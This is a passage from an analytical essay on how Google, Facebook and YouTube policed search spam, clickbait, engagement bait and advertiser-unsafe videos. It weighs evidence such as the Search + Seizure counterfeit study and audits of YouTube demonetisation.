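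Reports of attacks were common and hard to check. In the comments on Google's announcement of its disavow tool, one person wrote that somebody had aimed a thousand spammy links at a site he managed, and that its daily visitors fell from 80,000 to 40,000 when Penguin arrived. He said the owner had always refused to build links. Another joked that the tool had taken away his weapon against a client who owed him $8,000. The first story may well be true, though it relies on the account of someone who could see the site's traffic but not Google's reasons.

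Cutts could see them, and he was sceptical. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Matt Cutts* (2013), he said that people talked about negative SEO far more than they attempted it, partly because an attacker could never be sure that the links wouldn't help the target. He added that many of the supposedly successful attacks Google had investigated "didn't hold up". In one case, Google had already caught the supposed victim for spammy links going back years. His account is better informed than the complaints, but Google was judging its own system, and it didn't publish how many cases it had examined or how many had turned out to be real.

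Google's switch to ignoring bad links should have removed most of the danger. MarTech's *Penguin 4.0*, written by a practitioner who had waited for the update, said that the change made negative SEO much less feasible. The remaining danger depends on how reliably Google recognises bad links, since any it misses still count, and on whether a reviewer can tell who bought the links before applying a manual action.

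Accusations continued anyway. Rappler, a news site, quotes someone who "completely believed" that a competitor was behind a huge jump in links from disreputable domains, because the links looked too targeted to be random. According to Rappler, Google had denied for years that such attacks worked, and its search analyst John Mueller was still dismissing them in March 2021. *Extending the BEND Framework to Webgraphs* (2025), a paper on measuring manipulation in networks of links, lists paying for low-quality links to a competitor among the common strategies. People evidently still try this, but none of these sources includes a controlled test of whether it works.

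### The owner as cleaner

In October 2012, six months after the first Penguin release, Google introduced a tool that let site owners disavow links to their sites. It was mainly for owners who had received a manual action and a message about "unnatural links". Google wanted them first to get as many of the bad links as possible removed, which meant writing to the people who ran the linking sites. For the links that remained, owners could upload a text file listing the pages or whole domains whose links they wanted Google to ignore.

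This was more help than Panda's victims had received, because owners at least learned from the message what kind of problem Google had found. But they still had to do most of the work themselves. One agency commented that it had spent months contacting website owners about links from its client's past. Another commenter asked why he should work as Google's police. Others worried that spammers would feel free to buy links, since they could use the tool to disavow them if caught.

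SEO Book's *Google Disavow Tool* made the best objection. If Google had already decided that certain links were bad, it could have discounted them without making owners guess which ones it meant. Four years later, Penguin began doing roughly this. Google may have waited because its software wasn't yet good enough at telling bad links from good ones, though it did not give this as a reason. If its software was the reason, the owners' files would have been useful to it.

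Guessing which links to disavow was also risky. Google's current help page, *Disavow links to your site*, warns that incorrect use of the tool can harm a site's performance in search, since an owner may disavow links that were helping. It tells owners to use the tool only if they have a considerable number of bad links and these have caused a manual action or probably will. It adds that most sites do not need the tool. The US Small Business Administration's *How to Protect Your Small Business from a Negative SEO Attack*, by contrast, advises firms to disavow hostile links and involve an expert to separate them from the good ones. A small firm that follows this advice pays for a clean-up that Google considers unnecessary in most cases.

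Microsoft's search engine, Bing, dropped its disavow tool in September 2023. Google still offers one, though Search Engine Roundtable notes that Google has said it may drop it one day. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: The Disavow Tool Does Have Effects* (2026), Mueller told a site owner that the tool still had "its place & time". Real-time Penguin shortened one kind of wait for site owners, but Mueller also said that an owner who fixes a site after a broad spam update may still wait many months to see the effect.

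### Following the counterfeiters for eight months

Google's figures for Penguin, like those for Panda, counted only the searches whose results changed. The best outside evidence from those years is *Search + Seizure* (Wang, Der and colleagues, 2014), which tracked 52 search campaigns run by sellers of fake designer goods and examined how well search penalties, warning labels and the seizure of web addresses worked against them. The data run from November 13, 2013 to July 15, 2014. Google released no version of Penguin in that period, so the study tests enforcement against search spam in general.

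These sellers had plenty of reason to persist. A fake of a $2,400 handbag sold for about $250 and could cost as little as $20 to make. When the researchers searched for "cheap louis vuitton", seven of the first ten results led to counterfeit shops. These results were doorways, pages made to rank well and send visitors to a shop. Most were on websites the sellers had hacked, and they looked harmless to Google's crawler.

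Wang and colleagues chose 16 markets, mostly single brands such as Nike and Tiffany, plus a few categories such as sunglasses. They compiled 100 search terms for each market and collected the top 100 results for each term every day. Their software visited pages both as a shopper would and as a search engine would, and checked for signs of disguise and of an online shop. They called a result that secretly led to a counterfeit shop a poisoned search result. In a hand-checked sample of about 1,800 results, the software correctly identified 532 poisoned results and missed 21, a recall of about 96%, with no false positives. This accuracy is unusually good, probably because the shops were so distinctive.

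Over the eight months, the software recorded 2.7 million poisoned results, counting a result once for each day it appeared. These results led through 27,000 doorway domains to 7,484 shops. In the five worst-affected markets, between 31% and 42% of the top 100 results were poisoned at some point.

The researchers then grouped the shops by campaign. They labelled 491 pages by hand and trained a classifier on the pages' underlying code, since a campaign tends to reuse its templates. On labelled pages withheld from training, the classifier identified the right campaign 86.8% of the time, against 1.9% for random guessing. They checked its predictions by hand and retrained it in several rounds. The 52 campaigns accounted for 58% of the poisoned results but only 11% of the shops, so a few large operations were responsible for much of the spam. Thousands of other shops could not be assigned to any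 campaign.

These shops numbered their orders in sequence, so the researchers could estimate sales by creating test orders and comparing their numbers. If a test order on Monday receives number 500 and another a week later receives 570, customers have started about 70 orders in between. The researchers created 1,408 test orders at 290 shops and left each one at the payment page. Shops issued the number before payment, and some customers would also have left without paying, so the method gives an upper limit on sales. It is better at showing whether sales are rising or falling.

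### What happened to orders when results disappeared

In the four campaigns that Wang and colleagues examined most closely, orders tended to rise and fall with the number of poisoned results. The clearest example was a campaign they called KEY, one of the largest, with 1,980 doorways and 97 shops. In mid-December 2013 most of its results vanished from the top 100, and Google labelled about half of the remainder as hacked. New orders soon slowed, and when the researchers tried to buy something, the shops no longer processed payments.

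This fits the idea that demotion cuts sales, and Wang and colleagues thought that Google's pressure had worked. But they wrote that they did not know what caused the drop in results. Google may have demoted the doorways, or KEY's operators may have stopped promoting them. If the operators were winding up the business for some other reason, such as a dispute with a supplier or a bank, results and orders would have fallen together even if Google had done nothing. Demand for gifts also changes around Christmas. Order numbers cannot distinguish between these explanations. The sample is also too small to average out other influences, since it covers four campaigns, represented by a handful of shops that the researchers picked for being visible and busy.

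Another campaign, MOONKIS, had almost nothing in the top ten results for most of March 2014, yet its orders stayed high. It still had hundreds of entries further down, and Wang and colleagues inferred that Google would need to push such results out of the top 100 altogether. That is reasonable, but the shops may also have ranked well for searches that nobody was tracking. Visitor records for one fake Chanel shop showed 174 doorways sending it customers, and the researchers' own searches had found only 83 of them.

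Google could have settled the question by demoting the doorways of randomly chosen shops for a few weeks and leaving the rest alone. Outsiders couldn't run that experiment, so they had to rely on events that happened to occur.

One seizure came closer to an experiment. On February 9, 2014, a brand took over the web address of a shop selling fake Abercrombie clothes to British customers, and the shop's orders slowed at once. Orders remained steady at three other shops in the same campaign that kept their addresses. A seasonal dip or a problem across the campaign would probably have affected all four. The evidence that the seizure hurt this shop is therefore stronger than the evidence that demotion hurt KEY, although it is a single case. The damage didn't last, because within 24 hours the campaign was sending the shop's visitors to a new address.

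### Too few, too late

Labels did much less than demotion might have done. Google warned shoppers that some sites might be hacked, but the warning appeared on only 2.5% of the poisoned results. Assuming that labelled and unlabelled results were equally popular, the labels could have prevented at most about 2.5% of the visits. Shoppers could also click through the warning.

Part of the problem was Google's policy of typically labelling only a hacked site's home page, when the inner pages were often the ones that led to the shop. Wang and colleagues calculated that labelling every poisoned result on the same sites would have raised the number of labels by about half, from 68,193 to 102,104. That would still have covered under 4% of the poisoned results, because most of the doorways were on sites that Google hadn't labelled at all.

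Google was also slow to apply the labels. It took between 13 and 32 days on average for the 694 doorways where the researchers could estimate the delay. The data had gaps, so the lower figure counts up to when they last saw a doorway unlabelled and the higher one to when they first saw the label. The average excludes another 588 doorways that already had a label when they first appeared in the data, and the far larger number that never got one.

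The brands had the backing of the courts but did little better. Two firms acting for them seized almost 40,000 domains in about two years, yet in the study's data the seizures affected 290 shops, or 3.9% of those the researchers saw. The true share may be somewhat higher, because Wang and colleagues did not expect their method to find every seized domain.

| | Greer, Burns & Crain | SMGPA |
|---|---|---|
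| Seized shops in the data | 214 | 76 |
| Average time in business before seizure | 58–68 days | 48–56 days |
| Shops that moved to a new address | 130 (61%) | 57 (75%) |
| Average time to move | 7 days | 15 days |

A shop that trades for two months, closes for a week and reopens loses about a tenth of its selling time. With SMGPA's longer gap, the loss is between a fifth and a quarter. Some of the shops in the bottom rows lost more than that, because the brands later seized 81 of the 187 replacements too. The remaining third of seized shops may have closed for good or reopened where the researchers did not see them. Other sellers moved before their shops were seized. The fake Chanel shop, for example, had already moved its visitors to a second address by the time a brand seized the first.

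Costs favoured the sellers. A new domain cost a few dollars and took minutes to register, while Wang and colleagues estimated that seizing one through the courts cost 50 to 100 times as much. Brands could spread the legal costs by including many domains in one lawsuit, and the two firms' cases averaged about 340 domains each. But most brands waited months between rounds of legal action, which gave the shops time to earn far more than the price of a new domain. Chanel and Uggs were exceptions, going to court roughly every two weeks.

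Seizing the doorways instead of the shops would have cut off customers more directly, but there were many more doorways than shops, and many belonged to innocent people whose sites the sellers had hacked. A brand that seized such a site could be liable for any harm this caused.

The researchers advised acting against whole campaigns. A seller who loses one shop can redirect the same doorways to another within a day, and a seller who loses a brand can promote a different one, but rebuilding everything at once would be much harder. Their classifier showed that an outsider could identify many of the connections, but 89% of the shops were still unassigned, so acting against all 52 campaigns would have left most shops open. The researchers also found that just three banks had handled their real purchases. They suggested targeting payments as well, but did not test this.

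## Facebook's changes against clickbait, 2013 to 2018

Content farms and link buyers tried to match what people typed into a search box. People don't type a query to see Facebook's News Feed, the stream of posts that appears when they open the site, so Facebook has to guess what each of them wants. Scientific American's *Why is THAT in my News Feed?* reported that Facebook showed a typical user about 300 of roughly 1,500 possible posts a day, after scoring each one on how the user had reacted to earlier posts. Adam Mosseri, who was running the News Feed by 2018, told Worth that Facebook tried to predict whether someone would like, comment on or share a post.

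Publishers who depended on Facebook wrote headlines to suit its predictions of what people would click. A headline that withheld the point of a story could get more clicks than one that gave it away, because people had to click to find out. El-Arini and Tang (2014), in *News Feed FYI*, called this "click-baiting" and explained that such posts got a lot of clicks, so Facebook showed them to more people and placed them higher.

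### Upworthy's winter

Upworthy, a site that tried to make worthy causes go viral, was famous for clickbait headlines. Its chief executive, Eli Pariser, later admitted that the headline "His first 4 sentences are interesting. The 5th blew my mind" was misleading.

In December 2013, *Helping You Find More News to Talk About* (Kacholia and Ji, 2013) announced that Facebook would show more "high quality" articles and fewer meme photos because users in its surveys preferred the articles. The announcement did not define quality. Lars Backstrom, the News Feed's manager, said in an interview quoted by Poynter that Facebook identified it "mostly at the source level". He agreed that Facebook might consider one publisher's content high quality and another's low. This approach was close to Panda's site-wide signal and carried the same risk for publishers whose work was mixed in quality.

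Upworthy's monthly visitors fell from a high of 87 million to 68 million in December and 49 million in January, according to the company's own figures in NPR's *Upworthy Was One of the Hottest Sites Ever* (2017). By November 2014 it had about 20 million. Digiday's *Facebook withdrawal*, using figures from the audience-measurement company comScore, reported that between November and January Upworthy lost 51% of its visitors, Elite Daily 47%, Vice 22% and the Huffington Post 16%. Vice and the Huffington Post also published ordinary journalism, so if Facebook caused their losses, its changes hurt publishers that were not just clickbait sites. Mental Floss seemed to have gained visitors, according to Poynter (2014).

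The timing strongly suggested that Facebook had caused the drop in Upworthy's traffic, but Upworthy's co-founder Peter Koechley said in Business Insider's *Facebook Changed How The News Feed Works* that November had been "a huge crazy spike of a month". A rebuttal on HuffPost attributed the spike to two extremely popular posts. BuzzFeed also relied on Facebook, but it grew from 22.6 million visitors in November to 26 million in January.

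According to comScore, Facebook sent Upworthy and Elite Daily far fewer visitors in January than in December, yet its share of their traffic stayed about the same. If Facebook had demoted these sites and nothing else had changed, its share should have fallen. Readers may have been tiring of the style, as Digiday suggested. Posts that did badly on Facebook may also have had fewer readers to pass them on by email or on other networks.

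When the decline continued into spring, Upworthy's leaders blamed themselves, according to Benton Institute's *Upworthy’s Traffic Is Still Headed Down. Blame Us, Not Facebook, Says Upworthy* (2014). By 2017 Pariser was blaming Facebook, which he thought had wanted to promote its own content over other people's. An unusual November could explain much of the fall to 49 million, but is a poor explanation for the drop to 20 million a year later. Facebook's changes probably caused some of the decline, though the public figures are too crude to show how much.

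### Counting the time after a click

Facebook's own data on clickbait were contradictory. Farhad Manjoo called clickbait a riddle because people told Facebook they hated teasing headlines and then clicked on them (New York Times Magazine, quoted in Memex's *Why fake news will be hard to fix*). In the survey El-Arini and Tang cited, people preferred the more informative headline 80% of the time.

In August 2014 Facebook began to look at whether people who clicked on an article came straight back to the News Feed, which it took as a sign that the article had disappointed them. It also compared clicks with likes and comments, since a post that many people opened but few liked or commented on was probably not worth opening.

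Time spent after a click is a better guide to satisfaction than the click itself, but Digiday warned that the rule might hurt publishers who delivered news efficiently. A reader may need only ten seconds to learn whether a court has ruled, while a teasing headline passes the test if it leads to a video that people watch for three minutes. Upworthy had already introduced its own measure, "attention minutes", in February 2014 to show that visitors stayed after clicking, according to Contently's *Why Brands Need to Pay Attention to Upworthy's Battle With Facebook* (2014).

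Some publishers responded much as Facebook had hoped. In *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook*, Garz and Szucs (2023) compared what German newspapers posted on Facebook with what they printed. They used the print editions to estimate what the newspapers would have posted without Facebook's changes of 2013 and 2014. The newspapers posted about 30% more news on substantive political issues than this estimate. They already employed reporters, so posting more of their work cost little. A site with no reporters would have had to hire some, which cost more than making a longer video.

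### Software that reads headlines

Two years later, Facebook admitted that the time measure had not been enough and began targeting the headlines themselves. Peysakhovich and Hendrix (2016) wrote in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* that Pages, the accounts that publishers and businesses use, were still relying on clickbait.

Facebook staff first sorted tens of thousands of headlines by whether they withheld information that readers needed to understand what the article was about and whether they exaggerated the story. Team members checked one another's decisions. Software then looked for phrases that were common in the clickbait headlines and rare in the others, much as an email spam filter does.

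Facebook did not publish its formula, but an invented example shows how a phrase can serve as evidence of clickbait. Suppose "what happens next" appears in 4% of clickbait headlines and 0.1% of other headlines, so it is 40 times as common in clickbait. If only one headline in a hundred is clickbait, most headlines containing the phrase will still not be clickbait. A filter can flag fewer headlines wrongly by combining evidence from several phrases, or by waiting until a publisher has used them many times.

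Facebook demoted links from Pages and websites that consistently posted clickbait. Mosseri said in Business Insider's *Facebook is changing its News Feed to try to stomp out 'clickbait'* that the company was after "the worst offenders". In May 2017, Facebook announced that it would also judge individual posts, using hundreds of thousands of labelled headlines and treating withholding information and exaggeration as separate signals (Babu, Liu and Zhang, 2017, *New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines*).

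Publishers learned more from these announcements than Google had told them about Panda. Facebook gave them two fairly clear criteria with examples, and promised to stop demoting a Page once it stopped posting clickbait. But it gave no figures for how much less clickbait people saw or how many honest headlines it demoted. Its method could also miss headlines that broke the rule, because a writer could drop "you'll never believe" and still withhold what happened.

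### Begging for likes

By 2017 some publishers were openly asking readers for the reactions that Facebook counted. In December, *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook* (Silverman and Huang, 2017) announced that Facebook would demote such posts, giving the example "LIKE this if you're an Aries!" Staff had again labelled hundreds of thousands of examples to train the software. Pages that repeatedly used the tactic would face a stricter demotion, which Facebook phased in over several weeks so that publishers could adapt. Facebook exempted posts that asked for help finding a missing child, donations to charity or travel tips.

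Facebook extended the rule to comments in November 2018 and to the audio in videos in January 2019. Publishers had presumably moved their requests to places the software did not check, although Facebook did not say so.

Chiou and Tucker (2025), in *Algorithms and Online News*, measured what happened to 136 news sites. They compared referrals from Facebook with referrals from Twitter, which had not changed its ranking, to allow for months when people simply read more or less news:

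effect = (Facebook after / Facebook before) / (Twitter after / Twitter before)

The result was 0.86, a relative fall of 14%. Newer sites lost more than long-established ones. Sites that were good at search engine optimisation recovered faster, so some of the lasting damage depended on a publisher's skill at adapting rather than on whether it had used engagement bait.

However, the estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and the check for an earlier trend is less reassuring than Chiou and Tucker suggest. Facebook referrals fell by about 20% relative to Twitter between October and November, before the rule existed. That drop is not statistically significant, but it is larger than the effect they attribute to the rule.

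### Thirty points for a comment

Less than four weeks after saying it would demote posts that begged for comments, Facebook announced that it would favour posts that started conversations. Mosseri (2018) wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the News Feed would prioritise friends and family and posts that led to "meaningful interactions". Facebook would show less from publishers, and Pages whose posts drew few comments could lose the most reach. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, complained that watching video or reading news was too often "just a passive experience" (Nieman Lab, 2018).

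In 2021, the Wall Street Journal obtained internal documents that revealed how Facebook measured its success. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes a points system in which a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a significant comment or a reshare with text was worth 30. Facebook then adjusted the points for how closely the people involved were connected. Before that adjustment, an insulting comment could earn as many points as a complimentary one.

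The best-known site to close was LittleThings, a four-year-old publisher of feel-good stories and videos for women. It shut down at the end of February 2018, and 100 people lost their jobs, according to Digiday's *LittleThings shuts down, a casualty of Facebook news feed change*. In a memo quoted by Nieman Lab, its executives told staff that the change had been "catastrophic" and had cut organic traffic, the visitors it did not pay for, by 75%. The figure is the company's own, and the company had an interest in blaming Facebook, but a site so dependent on one source of traffic could hardly survive a loss of that size. Columbia Journalism Review's *Another news site that relied on Facebook shuts down* (2018) reported that Rare, a conservative site that had reached 22 million visitors a month, announced its closure days later.

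LittleThings is hard to classify as a target or a bystander. It had mastered tactics that later fell out of favour on Facebook, according to Digiday's *Live by the algorithm, die by the algorithm*. But the January change reduced the reach of publishers in general rather than targeting clickbait, and a feel-good video that people watched without commenting was what Zuckerberg had called passive.

News publishers also lost traffic, though most had not been accused of anything. Hagey and Horwitz cite comScore figures showing that total traffic fell 12% at ABC News, 13% at BuzzFeed and 46% at Breitbart in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months. Slate said that Facebook was sending it less than a fifth as many visitors as a year earlier, but its decline had begun in 2017.

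Smaller newsrooms had more varied results. *Facebook Friends?* (Gruen and Townes, 2018) compared the three months before and after the change at eight nonprofit news organisations, including ProPublica. The number of visitors from Facebook fell at five of them, by as much as 33%, and rose at three. The largest gain, 54%, went to a site that benefited from a major news story on its subject. Gruen and Townes suggest that most of the links may have been shared by readers rather than by the organisations' own Pages, in which case the change could have helped.

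Chiou and Tucker found no measurable effect of the January change on their 136 sites, but the change may still have had one. Their data cover only two months after it, and their margin of error allows for anything from a fall of about 19% to a rise of about 14%. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) still treated it as an open question whether Facebook's changes mainly affected untrustworthy sources or news in general.

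Publishers could not easily leave Facebook. The Reuters Institute's *Private Sector News, Social Media Distribution, and Algorithm Change* drew on interviews at 12 newspapers and broadcasters in Europe. Facebook's frequent changes frustrated many of them, but they still concentrated their social media work on the platform.

### Anger as a way to get comments

In the autumn of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed a senior Facebook official about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". The post had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's videos and its articles on animals and self-care were doing poorly. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

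He had a commercial reason to complain, but Facebook's own data scientists took the point seriously. They wrote that the new approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news, and that publishers and parties were turning to outrage because it produced comments and reshares. Another internal memo stated that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares". The social media team of one Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative, and blamed the ranking change. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

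The parties' accounts are weaker evidence than the memos, since politicians who have been unpleasant have a reason to blame an algorithm. But the response they describe makes sense under the points system. Facebook had just begun penalizing posts that asked for comments while giving comments more weight, so publishers had a reason to provoke people instead. Similarly, ranking by clicks had rewarded teasing headlines, and ranking by time spent had rewarded whatever kept people on a page. The German newspapers show that adapting to a new measure can be harmless, or even useful, when the easiest way to score well is also what the platform wants. Under the points system, however, publishers could get comments more easily by provoking arguments than by starting good conversations.

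*Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement* (Shaw, 2025), a study by an outsider, supports part of the internal research. It used Meta's data on how often people of different political leanings saw and shared links. After the January 2018 change, Facebook's tendency to spread a shared article to politically similar users rose by 117%, and engagement shifted from reliable mainstream outlets towards less reliable ones. Shaw also found more engagement with divisive articles, but is less confident of this because it relies on software estimates of how divisive each article was. The study measures what users saw and shared, so it cannot confirm that publishers had changed what they wrote.

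Facebook disputed the Journal's account. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, said the newspaper's series contained "deliberate mischaracterizations" and attributed false motives to the company's leaders. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true, but the claim in the memos was narrower and concerned what the new ranking rewarded. Backstrom, by then a vice president, came closer to conceding that claim when he said that people would exploit any optimisation in some way.

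The documents also show that users found posts from close friends and family more meaningful, and that the change slowed a fall in commenting that had worried the company. These benefits made the change harder to undo. In spring 2020, after promising tests, Facebook reduced the boost for posts it expected to spread through chains of reshares, but only for civic and health information. Anna Stepanov, who led the team proposing a wider change, reported that Zuckerberg would not accept a "material tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions, the measure her team was trying to correct. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

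## YouTube's automated demonetisation from 2017, and machine removal in 2020

Facebook's News Feed changes affected how many people saw a post. YouTube could also demonetise a video, because it shared advertising revenue with creators in its Partner Program. From 2017 it relied increasingly on software to decide which videos could carry ads, and in 2020 it let software remove far more videos without human review.

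### The advertisers' boycott and the yellow icon

More than 250 advertisers boycotted YouTube in March 2017 after reports that ads were running next to extremist videos, according to MarTech's *Timeline*. Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, apologised in *Expanded safeguards for advertisers* (2017). He promised to remove ads from more of the hateful and derogatory material on the site, and to keep them off riskier videos unless a brand chose otherwise. People were uploading more than 400 hours of video a minute, so he said Google would also hire many more reviewers and build machine-learning tools to help them.

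Schindler nevertheless considered the problem small. According to Tubefilter's *YouTube Further Updates Ad Safeguards* (2017), Google said that fewer than one in a thousand of the ads it showed for these companies had appeared with extremist videos. If unsuitable videos were that rare, most of the videos a classifier flagged would be innocent. Unsuitable videos were probably more common than that, because YouTube's advertising rules also covered swearing, tobacco, controversial subjects and much else. But broad rules also gave the software more borderline cases to classify.

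*Paying Attention to the Algorithm Behind the Curtain* (Dunna, Keith and colleagues, 2022) describes how the system worked by 2020. Software assessed each new video at upload and could reverse its decision several times in the first 48 hours. A yellow dollar icon on the creator's dashboard meant few ads or none. The creator could appeal to a human reviewer, but the review could take from a few hours to several weeks, and many videos get most of their views in the first two days. By contrast, Schindler had promised advertisers that Google would soon resolve their complaints in less than a few hours.

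Creators learned to upload a video as unlisted, which hid it from the public, and wait 20 to 60 minutes for the software's decision. They could then publish the video, appeal the decision, or edit the video and try again. YouTube itself offered this option, which spared honest creators a loss of income but also let anyone test what the software would accept.

In October 2017 YouTube updated the classifier after training it on more than a million human reviews. Tubefilter's *YouTube Says New Technology Will Result In 30% Fewer Videos* (2017) reported that the new version would flag 30% fewer videos and restore full advertising to "millions" of videos. If the videos it stopped flagging were suitable, at least 30% of the earlier flags had been mistakes. Marketing Dive instead described the change as 30% fewer *misclassified* videos, which would have left 70% of the mistakes in place. A year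 later, YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, said that another update had improved the icons' accuracy by 10%, according to Tubefilter. That figure does not distinguish between videos the software wrongly flagged and unsuitable ones it missed.

In April 2018, YouTube (2018) also announced a pilot that asked creators what was in their videos and combined their answers with the judgements of software and reviewers. Its stated aim was to reduce false positives. By 2020, creators with a good record could certify a video themselves and earn from it immediately, but YouTube could withdraw the privilege if later checks contradicted them. YouTube's *Understanding additional reviews for monetization* describes a more recent experiment, in which YouTube automatically sends videos that receive a yellow icon for another review. A person may carry out that review, and the creator doesn't have to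 appeal first.

### The threshold of 1,000 subscribers

YouTube also reduced the number of channels it had to assess. In a December 2017 letter to creators, YouTube (2017) complained about people spamming the site with videos that only pretended to be family-friendly. The next month, YouTube (2018) announced that a channel would need 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year to earn advertising revenue. Existing channels that fell short would lose their ads on February 20, 2018.

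Since April 2017, channels had needed 10,000 lifetime views. Abou El-Komboz, Kerkhof and Loh (2023) calculate in *Platform Partnership Programs and Content Supply* that a channel could reach this with as little as 83 hours of viewing, because a view could be as short as 30 seconds. The new rule required 48 times as much viewing, all within a year. YouTube said that 99% of the affected channels had earned less than $100 in the previous year, and 90% had earned less than $2.50 in the previous month.

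This kind of threshold is easy to apply, but it measures only audience size. A spammer with a large following could keep ads that a careful amateur with 800 subscribers would lose. YouTube accepted that size alone did not make a channel suitable and continued to check spam and abuse flags.

Abou El-Komboz and colleagues tested how the loss affected German creators by comparing channels just below 1,000 subscribers with channels just above. They reasoned that small differences in subscriber numbers are largely luck, so if the two groups behaved alike before the rule and differently afterwards, the rule was probably the cause. Their main sample contained 484 creators with 900 to 1,200 subscribers.

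In the six months after the change, creators who lost access uploaded about 2.8 fewer videos a month than those who kept it, a large effect given that the sample average was only 3.2. Their videos also covered a narrower range of topics and received a slightly lower share of likes, though the evidence on likes is weaker. The two groups had shown no significant differences before the change.

The lost income was probably too small to explain all of this. The fall in uploads appeared only among more experienced creators, and Abou El-Komboz and colleagues suggest that these creators felt the loss of partner status more strongly. The estimate excludes creators who left YouTube altogether, who made up roughly 46% of the original data by late 2020. A statistical correction for this did not change the main results.

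Most of these creators had done nothing wrong, so the study is mainly evidence of collateral damage. It does not measure how much spam the threshold prevented. YouTube evidently still found the approach useful. From February 1, 2027, new applicants will need 8,000 hours of viewing in a year, or 20 million views of its short videos, called Shorts, in 90 days. YouTube calls these the first significant changes to the programme since 2018. It also has a separate rule against "inauthentic content". Existing members will stay in the programme this time, but those with fewer than 10 million Shorts views in 90 days will lose their share of revenue from Shorts.

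### An audit from the outside

Only a video's creator could see its yellow icon, so researchers needed another way to tell which videos had lost their ads. Until November 2020, YouTube showed ads only on videos that earned money for their creators. Dunna and colleagues therefore wrote software that loaded a video's page five times and looked for the code YouTube used to schedule ads. If the code was missing every time, they counted the video as not earning money.

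The researchers monitored 354,884 new videos from 9,695 channels between July 22 and September 9, 2020, checking each video at least once every two hours. They found just over half of the channels through YouTube's list of trending videos. To include enough controversial material, they also collected links from 326 Reddit forums that were either about politics or had broken Reddit's rules. They added related channels from both sources.

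About 0.5% of the videos in the sample lost their ads after publication. Of these, 1,242 did not get them back during the study and 484 did. But another 40,851 videos never showed an ad. The software may have rejected many of them at upload, or their creators may have chosen not to run ads, and the audit could not distinguish these cases. The share of videos that YouTube demonetised could therefore have been anywhere from about 0.5% to 13%.

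Twenty-eight percent of the videos that visibly lost their ads regained them, which Dunna and colleagues see as a sign of a high false-positive rate. The figure may understate the errors, because some creators will have accepted a wrong decision. It also mixes copyright claims with decisions under YouTube's advertising rules, which YouTube handles separately. Basketball videos, for example, had one of the highest demonetisation rates, probably because many contained copyrighted footage from games.

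The clearest differences were between channels of different sizes.

| Subscribers | Videos that lost ads | Share that regained them | Median time to regain them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 0.47% | 19.9% | 228 hours |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 0.49% | 30.2% | 133 hours |
| Over 1 million | 0.33% | 41.2% | 113 hours |

Small channels that got their ads back typically waited nine and a half days, about twice as long as channels with more than a million subscribers. This was at least partly deliberate, because YouTube told creators that reviewers gave priority to videos with a lot of traffic. That policy makes sense if the aim is to correct the most expensive mistakes first, but a small channel has less chance of attracting traffic while it waits.

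The gap between 20% and 41% is harder to interpret because the audit had no data on appeals. Reviewers may have been more generous to large channels, but the creators of those channels may also have appealed more often.

Large creators had better access to help. In March 2017, YouTube (2017) told creators that anyone with a demonetised video could appeal. Later, a video needed at least 1,000 views in a week to qualify for human review, unless its channel had more than 10,000 subscribers. YouTube also assigned a manager to channels with over 100,000 subscribers, and some creators used their contacts at the company to challenge decisions.

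Even star creators complained that traditional media companies got better treatment. Casey Neistat, who had millions of subscribers, lost the ads on a video about the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, while the television host Jimmy Kimmel's monologues about the shooting still carried them. Neistat suggested that this might not be favouritism, because Kimmel's network had a different contract and could sell its own ads. YouTube's software may have judged both men's videos the same way, but only Neistat's ad income depended on its decision.

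Losing ads may also have slowed channels' growth in views. Dunna and colleagues compared how fast channels gained views in the weeks before and after a video lost its ads, using channels without a demonetised video as a control. Growth fell by 11.8 percentage points relative to the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 21.5. The fall was about 30 points for channels with 100,000 to one million subscribers. The estimate for channels below 100,000 was positive but too uncertain to mean much, so the audit does not show that the smallest channels suffered most. Controversial videos might also put viewers off with or without ads, which could explain some of the slowdown.

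Other researchers looked at whether the restrictions reached the kind of material that advertisers wanted to avoid. *Conspiracy Brokers* (2022) found that conspiracy videos that had shown at least one ad showed ads on about 20% of visits, compared with almost 50% for ordinary videos. The study also found 182 channels that showed ads on some videos but none on others, even after 30 visits. At a 20% chance per visit, only about one video in 800 would go 30 visits without an ad, so YouTube was very probably withholding ads from particular videos, as the policy intended. The ads that remained on conspiracy videos were more often predatory.

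### The complaints of LGBTQ creators

LGBTQ creators accused the software of treating ordinary words about their lives as unsuitable for advertisers. One uploaded the same video under the titles "gay couple" and "straight couple", and reported that only the version with "gay" in its title lost its ads. A single pair of uploads is weak evidence, since another creator said one of their own videos had lost its ads twice and kept them on the third try. Many uploads with randomly assigned titles would have been a better test.

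Dunna and colleagues found no simple list of forbidden words. The title word with the highest demonetisation rate was "spiderman", at 30% of 56 videos. Earlier research had found Spider-Man in many inappropriate videos aimed at children, so the software may have learned to associate the character with such videos.

The audit identified 740 videos with LGBTQ terms in their captions and found that 0.512% of them lost their ads, almost exactly the average rate. But that is only about four videos, and two more would have raised the rate by half, so the test is too small to show that the complaints were wrong. The audit also missed any video that the software rejected at upload, and it took place after the best-known complaints. More worryingly, videos about Islam lost their ads more than eight times as often as average and regained them in only 1.9% of cases. The researchers looked at the most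 typical examples and could not see why.

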